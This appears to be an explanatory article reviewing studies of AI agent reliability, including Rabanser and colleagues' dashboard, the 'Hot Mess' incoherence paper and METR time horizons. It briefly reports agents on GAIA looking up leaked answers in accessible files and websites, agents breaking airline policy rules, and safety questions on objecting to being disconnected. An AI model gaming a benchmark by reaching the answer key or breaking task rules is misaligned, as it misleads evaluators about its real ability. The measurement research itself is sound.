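In *New Paper*, a post about an early version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that a straight line through the results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. If the line was between 80% and 85% at the time, it was rising by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points a year.

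In the dashboard's scores, averaged over the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The correlation between the two, calculated from these scores, is 0.92. On average, an agent with accuracy 10 percentage points higher has reliability about 0.026 higher.

The relationship between accuracy and reliability is weaker on GAIA than on τ-bench. In the scores in *Benchmark: GAIA*, the correlation is 0.76, and reliability is 1.8 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy. In the scores of 13 agents in *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which date from before the study's final update, the correlation is 0.92 and reliability is 3.8 points higher. These figures compare agents and don't measure change per year, but they are consistent with the finding that reliability improved more on τ-bench.

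Agents start much closer to the top of the reliability scale than to the top of the accuracy scale, so a smaller rise in reliability does not by itself show slower progress. The lowest-ranked agent on the dashboard fails 83% of its tasks and the highest-ranked fails 25%, a reduction of 70%. Their reliability scores fall short of a perfect 1 by 0.31 and 0.13 respectively, so the highest-ranked agent's gap is 58% smaller. By this comparison, reliability improves only slightly less than accuracy.

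The next table, calculated from the same dashboard, shows which parts of the overall score go along with accuracy.

| Score | Range across 15 agents | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Robustness | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.92 |

About three quarters of the rise in overall reliability with accuracy comes from predictability, because of how predictability is calculated. An agent that claims to be 100% confident after every task scores 1 on each success and 0 on each failure, so its predictability equals its accuracy. If its accuracy improves from 50% to 60% and it still claims 100% confidence every time, its predictability rises by 10 points and its overall reliability by 3.3 points.

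The agents on τ-bench are close to this. Rabanser and colleagues found that all of them were severely overconfident, with modest improvements only in newer Claude models. In the scores for 13 agents, predictability is within 11 points of accuracy for every agent and within 6 points for eight.

The post about the early version says the measures were designed so that better accuracy does not automatically bring better reliability. The Brier score doesn't meet that aim when agents are overconfident, so much of the moderate improvement on τ-bench may be better accuracy counted again as reliability. The individual measures are a better guide to what has changed.

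### Results for each dimension

Safety improved markedly. The least accurate agent on the dashboard broke at least one rule in 33% of its tasks, while the six agents with the highest overall reliability did so in 1% to 6%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the 26 airline tasks, since hardly any agent broke a rule on GAIA. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. An agent that does this usually also fails the task, so better accuracy probably explains some of the improvement. Rabanser and colleagues list the use of a model, GPT-4o, to judge violations among the study's limitations.

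Calibration also improved, most of all in Claude models. An overconfident agent can improve its calibration, like its Brier score, just by becoming more accurate. But the agent with the best calibration on GAIA, at 0.97, had an accuracy of only 68.5%, so its stated confidence must have been much closer to its real success rate than if it had always claimed to be certain. Claude Opus 4.7, however, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

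Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved much less. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as the probability that an agent reports more confidence after a randomly chosen success than after a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Recent models did better on τ-bench, but only the confidence of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 helped much in picking out the tasks they had solved. Discrimination did not clearly improve on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA solved 79% of the tasks but had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, while the least accurate solved 13% and scored 0.73.

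An agent can therefore be well calibrated on average without indicating which tasks it is likely to fail. If it succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one, a company cannot use those reports to decide which cases a person should check.

Outcome consistency barely improved, and the latest models did not reliably score higher on both benchmarks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if they split three to two. The highest score on GAIA, 0.84, therefore means that the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 17% and 25% of the tasks, or about 28 to 41 of the 165. For the lowest score, 0.58, the share is between 44% and 66%.

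Across runs, the agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. Average scores range from 0.77 to 0.90 for using the same mix of actions and from 0.58 to 0.78 for using them in the same order. Costs also varied between runs, especially on GAIA, where websites differ and an agent may need many more steps on one attempt than on the next.

Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to faults and format changes. Few errors reached the agents, which partly explains the fault scores, and Rabanser and colleagues call for tougher disturbances.

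Sensitivity to rewording varied far more. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA kept only 77% of its accuracy when the tasks were reworded in the style of a hurried user, which would lower it from 68.5% to about 53%. Another agent with similar accuracy kept 96%. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that misreading a request does less damage there because few actions are possible, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search. As in the Qwen3 tests, some of the loss may come from flawed rewordings. Unlike the mismatch rate, the share of accuracy kept also doesn't capture changes that cancel out in the average.

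### Measuring outcome consistency with five runs

If an agent succeeds on a task half the time, its expected outcome consistency over five runs is 0.2, not 0. The five outcomes are identical 6% of the time (a score of 1), split four to one 31% of the time (0.36) and split three to two 63% of the time (0.04). The average of these scores, weighted by probability, is 0.2.

The same upward bias affects every task whose outcome is uncertain. If p is the true probability of success and K the number of runs, the observed success rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/K. The score squares a quantity based on that rate, and squaring turns random variation in either direction into a higher average. The expected score is

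(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K.

The second term is the bias. It is largest at p = 0.5, disappears for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and shrinks as the number of runs grows. With 20 runs, the expected score at p = 0.5 would be 0.05.

For five runs, the formula simplifies to 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true score. The ranking of agents stays the same on average, but differences between them shrink by a fifth, so a true gain of 10 points over two years would appear as 8. Progress therefore looks slightly slower than it was, but a large improvement would not look negligible.

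Multiplying the distance between the score and 1 by K/(K − 1), or 1.25, removes the bias. This lowers the GAIA scores from 0.84 and 0.58 to 0.80 and 0.48. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave the bias in because they want to describe the runs they observed. But a customer cares about the next run, which the corrected figure estimates better.

Random error matters more than bias on τ-bench. With only 26 tasks, an agent's outcome consistency would have a margin of error of about 0.15 if the tasks were a random sample of possible requests. Comparing two agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but a small yearly improvement could still go unnoticed.

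### Smaller models and reasoning models

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The *Key Findings* page of their dashboard presents this explanation as established, although the study did not test it. The comparison also relies on product tiers, such as Google's Flash and Pro models, instead of parameter counts.

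Two other explanations are possible. Consistency includes the order of actions and the cost of each run, so an agent that reaches the same correct result in different ways gets a lower score. An agent that fails a task every time also gets a high score for outcome consistency, and weaker models do this more often.

The results by difficulty point to this second effect. Rabanser and colleagues sorted the GAIA tasks into easy, medium and hard. Some models were more consistent on the hard tasks, probably because they regularly failed them.

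The table shows the effect for six of the 15 agents on GAIA. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. The chance-corrected score works like Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Accuracy on GAIA | Outcome consistency, published | Corrected for five runs | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 34.4% | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
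| 54.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The least accurate agent has the same published score as two of the most accurate ones, but correcting for chance puts its score well below theirs. The four most accurate agents on GAIA have an average chance-corrected score of 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the other eleven. More accurate agents therefore tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks more consistently, though this is less visible in the published scores. The correlation is only about 0.5, and one agent with 63% accuracy has a chance-corrected score of just 0.47.

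Reasoning models were generally more reliable than non-reasoning models, but they gained less in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. Only the comparison of GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning keeps the underlying model the same. The other reasoning models also differ from the non-reasoning models in age and size.

On harder GAIA tasks, Gemini models and many Claude models took many more actions, and most models' resource use varied more from run to run.

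### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

Rabanser and colleagues use 26 of the 50 airline tasks because in 2025 Cuadron, Yu and colleagues found errors in the other 24. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy did not allow it. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some asked for actions on dates that had already passed.

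Removing the 24 tasks raised every agent's accuracy considerably. It also improved predictability and safety for almost every agent, with the largest gain in calibration. Before the removal, an agent that solved a task correctly and reported high confidence looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong.

Consistency and robustness, however, did not reliably improve. For outcome consistency, this follows from the formula, which gives the same result if all successes and failures are swapped. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that correctly solves a task five times gets 0% accuracy but a perfect consistency score. The same is true of a task that no agent can solve. Removing such tasks can therefore lower an agent's consistency score.

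Label errors therefore distort comparisons between accuracy and reliability, because they lower measured accuracy and predictability but can raise outcome consistency. Using the full set would also have hidden some progress, as label errors did in the older benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues corrected.

### From the early version to the conference version

The early version of the study covered 14 models released over 18 months. The version that Rabanser and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 covered 15. They added four newer models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7), so they must also have dropped three.

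They also corrected the formula for outcome consistency after four readers independently pointed out a mistake. The old formula estimated the variance of the outcomes with a correction for small samples, and divided it by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate. With five runs per task, this ratio is 1.25 whenever the outcomes are mixed. The formula then subtracted the ratio from 1, giving −0.25, which the program replaced with 0. A task with four successes and one failure thus got the same score as one with three successes and two failures.

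The old score was therefore the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The page for one agent, *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, shows an old score of 0.423 on τ-bench, which is 11 of the 26 tasks. This measure is usable and arguably easier to understand than the new one, but it isn't the smooth scale the researchers intended. The levels in the two versions also can't be compared. The early scores ranged from 30% to 75%, while the current ones, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87. Most or all of that rise could come from the new formula, which gives partial credit for mixed outcomes.

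A third change concerned GAIA, where Rabanser and colleagues found that agents could access the correct answers in several ways. A file in a directory the agent could open contained both the task and its answer. File paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The researchers blocked this access and repaired faults that had hindered agents, including a missing software component that had made every task with an Excel file fail.

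These repairs could raise or lower accuracy. If newer models were better at finding the leaked answers, the early version would have exaggerated how much accuracy improved and how far reliability lagged behind. An agent that looks up the answer on every run would also seem very consistent.

The main conclusion held after all three changes. Accuracy was still rising faster than overall reliability, and the gains were still larger on τ-bench than on GAIA. The findings that safety had improved and that larger models were not always more consistent also held. The finding on discrimination, a model's ability to distinguish its successes from its failures, became more favourable. In the early version, most models did no better than chance on one of the two benchmarks. In the later version, recent models had generally improved on τ-bench, though few were good at it.

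By late November 2026, the dashboard still showed the same 15 agents, the newest from May. The researchers noted that they had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. The study therefore has no results for the models that led Humanity's First Exam, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and cannot show whether the pattern has continued since.

### Whether greater accuracy will be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately even in highly capable agents. They accept that an agent that never fails would be an exception, just as a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group of people than for another. But they expect agents to remain far from that point, because researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks.

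In the post on the early version, Rabanser and colleagues say they think reliability would stop being a separate concern for agents working alone in high-stakes settings once their accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

The right threshold depends on the number of tasks and how serious an error is. At 99% accuracy, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day still fails 100 customers daily, and it matters whether the airline can foresee which ones. The objection already looks convincing at that accuracy if judged by true outcome consistency alone, which is at least 0.96. At 99.999%, the agent would fail one customer every ten days, and most airlines would probably accept that without being able to foresee which one.

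Another objection is that reliability can improve quickly even if it improves more slowly than accuracy. The researchers illustrate this with the straight line that reaches 100% in about three years. They don't think reliability will follow that line, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts. Suppose the score starts at 0.85 and rises to 0.90 in the first year, which cuts the gap to 1 by a third. If it keeps rising by 0.05 a year, it reaches 1 after three years. If the gap instead keeps shrinking by a third each year, the score is about 0.96 after three years, passes 0.99 in the seventh year and takes more than 12 years to reach 0.999. Two years of noisy results are not enough to tell which assumption is right.

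A company couldn't use either forecast to work out how often its agent will fail. The overall score averages a squared error in confidence, ratios of accuracies and several measures of variation, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that 99 out of 100 runs succeed. An agent could fail the same few tasks every time and still score close to 1 if it reported low confidence on them.

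## Longer reasoning: whether failures become more random

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests of agents, reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, and switching reasoning on made Qwen3's answers more consistent on three of the four sets of reworded questions. But models write their longest reasoning on the questions they find hardest, and agents succeed less often on longer tasks. Long outputs can therefore come with more failures even if reasoning prevents some of them. Saying that long reasoning causes results to vary, for example because each extra step is another chance to go wrong, is a stronger claim.

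*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined how failures change with reasoning length and model size. The researchers wanted to know whether very capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, so they split each model's error into bias and variance.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

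Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same on every run, and variance is the part that changes between runs. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A. If a model always answers B, its error is all bias. If it answers A on half its runs and B on the other half, its error is partly bias and partly variance. The bias is there because its average answer is half wrong, and the variance is there because each answer differs from that average.

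When a task is scored pass or fail and a model passes with probability p, the model's error is 1 − p. This error is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). At p = 0.5, each part is 0.25.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. A value of 0 means that every failure repeats exactly, and a value near 1 means that the model is right on average and its errors come from variation around that average. On pass-or-fail tasks, incoherence is also the chance that a failed run would succeed on a retry.

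The next table compares two invented models on pass-or-fail tasks. The last two rows show the outcome consistency and chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) described earlier.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error from bias (squared) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Error from variance | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total error | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Incoherence | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.80 |
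| Chance-corrected agreement | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The newer model fails a third as often as the older one, and its results vary half as much. Its incoherence is nevertheless higher, because its repeated errors fell faster than its erratic ones. Nearly every user would prefer the newer model. When it fails, a retry succeeds half the time, versus a third for the older model.

Incoherence therefore describes the mix of a model's failures, not their number. It also tends to rise with accuracy. On pass-or-fail tasks, it equals accuracy multiplied by 1 minus Fleiss' kappa, so if accuracy doubles and kappa stays the same, incoherence doubles.

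### Models, tasks and samples

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with reasoning on. These were current models in the summer of 2025. The tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, both multiple-choice;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 programming tasks in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and unit tests check the result;
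- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they placed ten sets of worked examples before the question in turn and collected three answers with each set. The variance on these tests therefore combines run-to-run variation with sensitivity to the examples. The agents attempted each programming task 30 times, and the error was the share of unit tests that their code failed.

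For the main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues split the error with a formula based on the logarithms of probabilities. A version based on squared differences gave similar results. They asked the Anthropic and OpenAI models to give a probability for each option, so that a model could indicate uncertainty instead of picking one answer at random.

The calculation assumes that every answer key is right, so a wrong key can add to the measured bias.

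### Longer reasoning on harder questions

Hägele and colleagues grouped the questions by the average length of a model's reasoning, or by the number of actions for the programming agents. Incoherence rose with length on every kind of task where they could measure it. On GPQA, incoherence rose at almost the same rate for all sizes of Qwen3, even though the larger models were more accurate. Length also predicted incoherence better than model size did there.

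Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, and Hägele and colleagues accept that sorting by reasoning length largely means sorting by task difficulty. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the result trivial, since anyone makes more random mistakes on harder tasks. But harder tasks could equally have made failures less random, as they probably did for some of Rabanser and colleagues' agents on the hardest GAIA tasks.

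Lower accuracy should also reduce incoherence if kappa stays the same, but here incoherence rose. On the programming tasks, both the total error and the share due to variance went up, so variance increased in absolute terms. Some of this increase may come from the test's limits of 250 messages and one hour per task. An agent that works close to a limit will finish in some runs and be cut off in others.

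The multiple-choice format may also contribute. A model that does not know the answer to an open question will usually be wrong every time, but given four options it can guess and sometimes be right.

### Whether the length itself is the cause

To hold difficulty constant, Hägele and colleagues split a model's answers to each question at the median reasoning length. On the programming tasks, they did the same with the number of actions. The longer half had clearly higher incoherence, while average accuracy was similar in both halves.

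This comparison rules out that long answers are more erratic only because they belong to different questions. It doesn't show that length makes answers erratic, because the researchers did not choose which answers would be long. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* suggests that, on many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support almost any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

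A run may also be long because something went wrong in it. Suppose a programming agent makes a bad edit early in one run and spends 40 more actions trying to repair it. The bad edit explains both why the run is long and why its result differs from those of other runs.

A better test is to change the amount of reasoning deliberately. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, which controls how much a model may reason, accuracy on GPQA improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning generally caused variation, incoherence should have risen. The result fits the evidence that reasoning helps on average.

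The developers do not publish how these budgets work, so a higher setting may change more than the length of the reasoning. Hägele and colleagues think a higher setting gives models more opportunity to go back and correct mistakes. They looked for signs of this in Qwen3 by counting uses of the word "Wait" in its reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to incoherence, and on MMLU, answers with higher counts were more incoherent.

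Averaging several answers reduced variance much more. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If averaging worked the same way for the newer model in the table above, averaging ten answers would cut its variance from 0.05 to 0.005 and its incoherence from 0.50 to 0.09, but its bias would still be 0.05.

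Averaging is much less useful for agents, because an action such as changing an airline booking can't be carried out ten times and averaged the way ten answers to a science question can.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, and compared the Qwen3 models within each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group and less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias as size increased, so incoherence rose, although the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

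The result for easy questions is clearer evidence of better reliability, because rising accuracy alone would tend to raise incoherence. On the hardest questions, the larger models may resemble the newer model in the table, making fewer errors of both kinds but in different proportions.

Hägele and colleagues nevertheless emphasized in their abstract that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the results were mixed at best. For Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM also pointed out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence of almost 1, although it would hardly ever make a mistake.

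In the comments on RobertM's post, one member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another member replied that the measure was always meant to describe the kind of error, not the amount, and defended the finding that incoherence does not consistently fall as models get larger. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result for long tasks as their most robust.

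*The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a different objection, that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies. Variation also isn't always a failure. As another commenter noted, the best strategy in some games is to choose moves at random, and a model that played this way would look incoherent if scored against a single correct move.

### Small models that imitate an optimizer

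Incoherence increased most clearly with size in models that Hägele and colleagues trained themselves. They recorded 20,000 sequences of steps by an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function by taking many small steps downhill. All the sequences came from one bowl-shaped function with four variables. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each step. These transformers were small, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

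They then let each model take 2,048 steps of its own from 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended from the lowest point. In models with more parameters, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model repeats its answers. The models used greedy decoding, so the variance must come from differences between starting points, not between repeated runs. Even the largest model was less than a hundredth the size of Qwen3-0.6B. RobertM argued that the smaller models missed the target because they lacked ability, and that their failures therefore reveal nothing about an AI system that pursues a different goal. One of the researchers replied that trends in error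 often extend from toy systems to much larger models.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which five people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how consistently they seemed to pursue their goals. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less consistent. However, seeming to pursue goals consistently is different from giving the same answer each time a question is asked.

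### Errors that accumulate within an answer

A model can also become less reliable over a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that this decline is steeper in larger models, although they start with fewer gaps in knowledge. The tests cover Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with reasoning turned off, and five models from the OLMo and Llama families.

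Chakrabarti had the models write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then used a statistical model to estimate the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, a set of open-ended questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

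| Qwen3 size | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The claim that larger models degrade faster depends on measuring the relative rise. In percentage points, the decline is largest for the 4B model. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, is the most accurate at both the start and the end of an answer, so a reader would still do better with it.

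The same problem affects the headline figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, which comes from biographies. The error rate there rose by a relative 5.8% for the 1.7B model and 229.6% for the 32B model. But 90.1% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its error rate could not have risen by more than about 11% even if every later claim had been false. Chakrabarti notes that the decline within answers is statistically significant in 20 of 22 tests. This is good evidence that answers get worse as they go on, but not that the decline keeps growing with model size.

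Part of the decline may come from the order in which models present facts. A biography usually opens with a person's profession and best-known work, and details that fewer sources mention come later. A small model gets both kinds wrong, while a larger one gets only the obscure details wrong.

Chakrabarti attributes the decline to errors that lead to more errors, because a model continues from whatever it has already written. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, Qwen3-8B made an unsupported claim 29% of the time after a supported one and 50% of the time after an unsupported one. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 74% and 80%. The ratio between the two rates rises with model size, but the difference is about 20 percentage points at 1.7B, 4B and 8B.

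### Disagreement with a stronger model

To look for the cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, which the paper calls an oracle. At every point in a text, both models assign a probability to each possible next token. Chakrabarti measured their disagreement by the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 0 when they are equal, and used its average over the tokens the model might choose as the bias and its variance as the "risk".

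Variance made up 31% of the squared disagreement with Qwen3-32B for the 1.7B model and 49% for the 14B model. Both bias and variance shrank, but bias shrank faster, as in the invented example above. This variance measures the spread over possible next tokens at one point in a text, so it doesn't directly show whether a second run would give a different answer. Disagreement with Qwen3-32B isn't necessarily an error either, since that model can be wrong.

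Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. When disagreement became high, a program changed the token probabilities to reduce the risk while keeping the average disagreement the same. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. This is stronger evidence for a cause than the correlations, but the figures come from the best of several settings for each model. The method also needs the stronger model running alongside, so some of the benefit may come from that model's knowledge.

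The study is a preprint by a single author, and no person checked a sample of Claude's labels. Because reasoning was off, the study provides no evidence on whether a long chain of reasoning makes the final answer less reliable.

### Answers in the wrong language

Harder questions can also produce systematic failures. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested five reasoning models and three others on mathematics problems in eight languages and at four difficulty levels. They told each model to reason and answer in the language of the problem.

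At the highest level, four of the five reasoning models gave fewer than 90% of their answers in the requested language in six or seven of the eight languages. The fifth, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, stayed above 90% in all eight, as did two of the three non-reasoning models. The other non-reasoning model fell short in one language.

The change could be abrupt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered in Bengali 98.1% of the time on the easiest problems and 0.5% of the time on problems one level harder. At that level it did not follow the instruction on 99.5% of attempts, a failure so consistent that it is almost entirely bias in the terms used above.

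The same model's accuracy rose as its language consistency fell, so a test that marked only the final answers would have recorded an improvement. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% in Bengali and from 4.5% to 35.7% in Swahili, where the model also stopped answering in the requested language. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it solved more problems by switching to a language it handles better.

The study varied the difficulty of the problems, not the length of the reasoning, so it cannot show that longer reasoning caused the switch. Two pairs of related models give some indication of what reasoning training does. Phi-4-mini-reasoning was about twice as accurate as Phi-4-mini-instruct (32.5% against 15.6%), but its rate of answering in the requested language fell below 90% in six languages instead of one. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was more accurate than the non-reasoning version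 (62.3% against 50.4%), and both kept answering in the requested language.

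## Longer tasks: time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit research institute, measures how demanding a task is by how long skilled people take to finish it. The length of a model's reasoning would be an awkward measure because it depends partly on the model. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

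*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and estimated that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that fails half the time is not reliable, so it also matters whether the 80% horizon has grown as fast.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's current test set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with no valid measured time, it uses an expert's figure instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

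Each model attempts each task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

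GPT-5's all-correct rate on these tasks was therefore about 33% and its any-correct rate about 67%. A horizon describes average success over many tasks of similar length, so it can't show how consistently a model repeats its result on any one task.

### Two reference values for the ratio

Dividing the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon shows how sharply success falls as tasks lengthen. A ratio close to 1 would mean that a model handles nearly everything up to a certain length and then fails abruptly. A low ratio means that its success rate falls gradually, starting with tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

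The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this decline in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

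In this model, an agent with failure rate λ completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Its 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ, and its 50% horizon, or half-life, is −ln 0.5 / λ. The failure rate cancels out when the first is divided by the second, so the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon for every agent. With a half-life of one hour, the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes.

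The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon depends on the slope, b, of METR's logistic curve. The curve gives the odds of success on a task of length t as (h/t)^b, where h is the 50% horizon. At 80% success the odds are four to one, so t/h = 0.25^(1/b). The ratio is 0.25 for a slope of 1 and 0.10 for a slope of 0.6. These slopes apply to the natural logarithm of task length. Dividing a slope per doubling of task length by ln 2 converts it to this scale, so 0.6 per doubling becomes 0.87 and gives a ratio of 0.20.

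The choice of curve matters more at higher success rates. The next table applies the three versions to a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Assumed curve | Ratio | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 3 h 13 min | 9 min |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 0.25 | 2 h 30 min | 6 min |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 0.10 | 1 h | 17 s |

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It says that estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

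### Both horizons for successive models

METR (2026) reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* that changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. Horizons are therefore comparable only if they were measured on the same version of the task set. The table gives METR's figures for selected models on the current version, and the ratio calculated from them.

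METR also corrected its fitting method in March 2026. The figures marked "original" appear to predate the correction, since those METR published in January are unchanged. For Claude Opus 4.6, Wikipedia's *METR* lists both the earlier and the corrected figures.

| Model | Release | Fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | original | 3.5 min | 37 s | 0.18 |
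| GPT-4o | May 2024 | original | 6 min | 57 s | 0.16 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | original | 38 min | 6 min | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | original | 1 h | 10 min | 0.17 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | original | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | original | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | original | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | original | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 0.14 |
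| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | original | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | corrected | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | corrected | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | corrected | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 0.16 |
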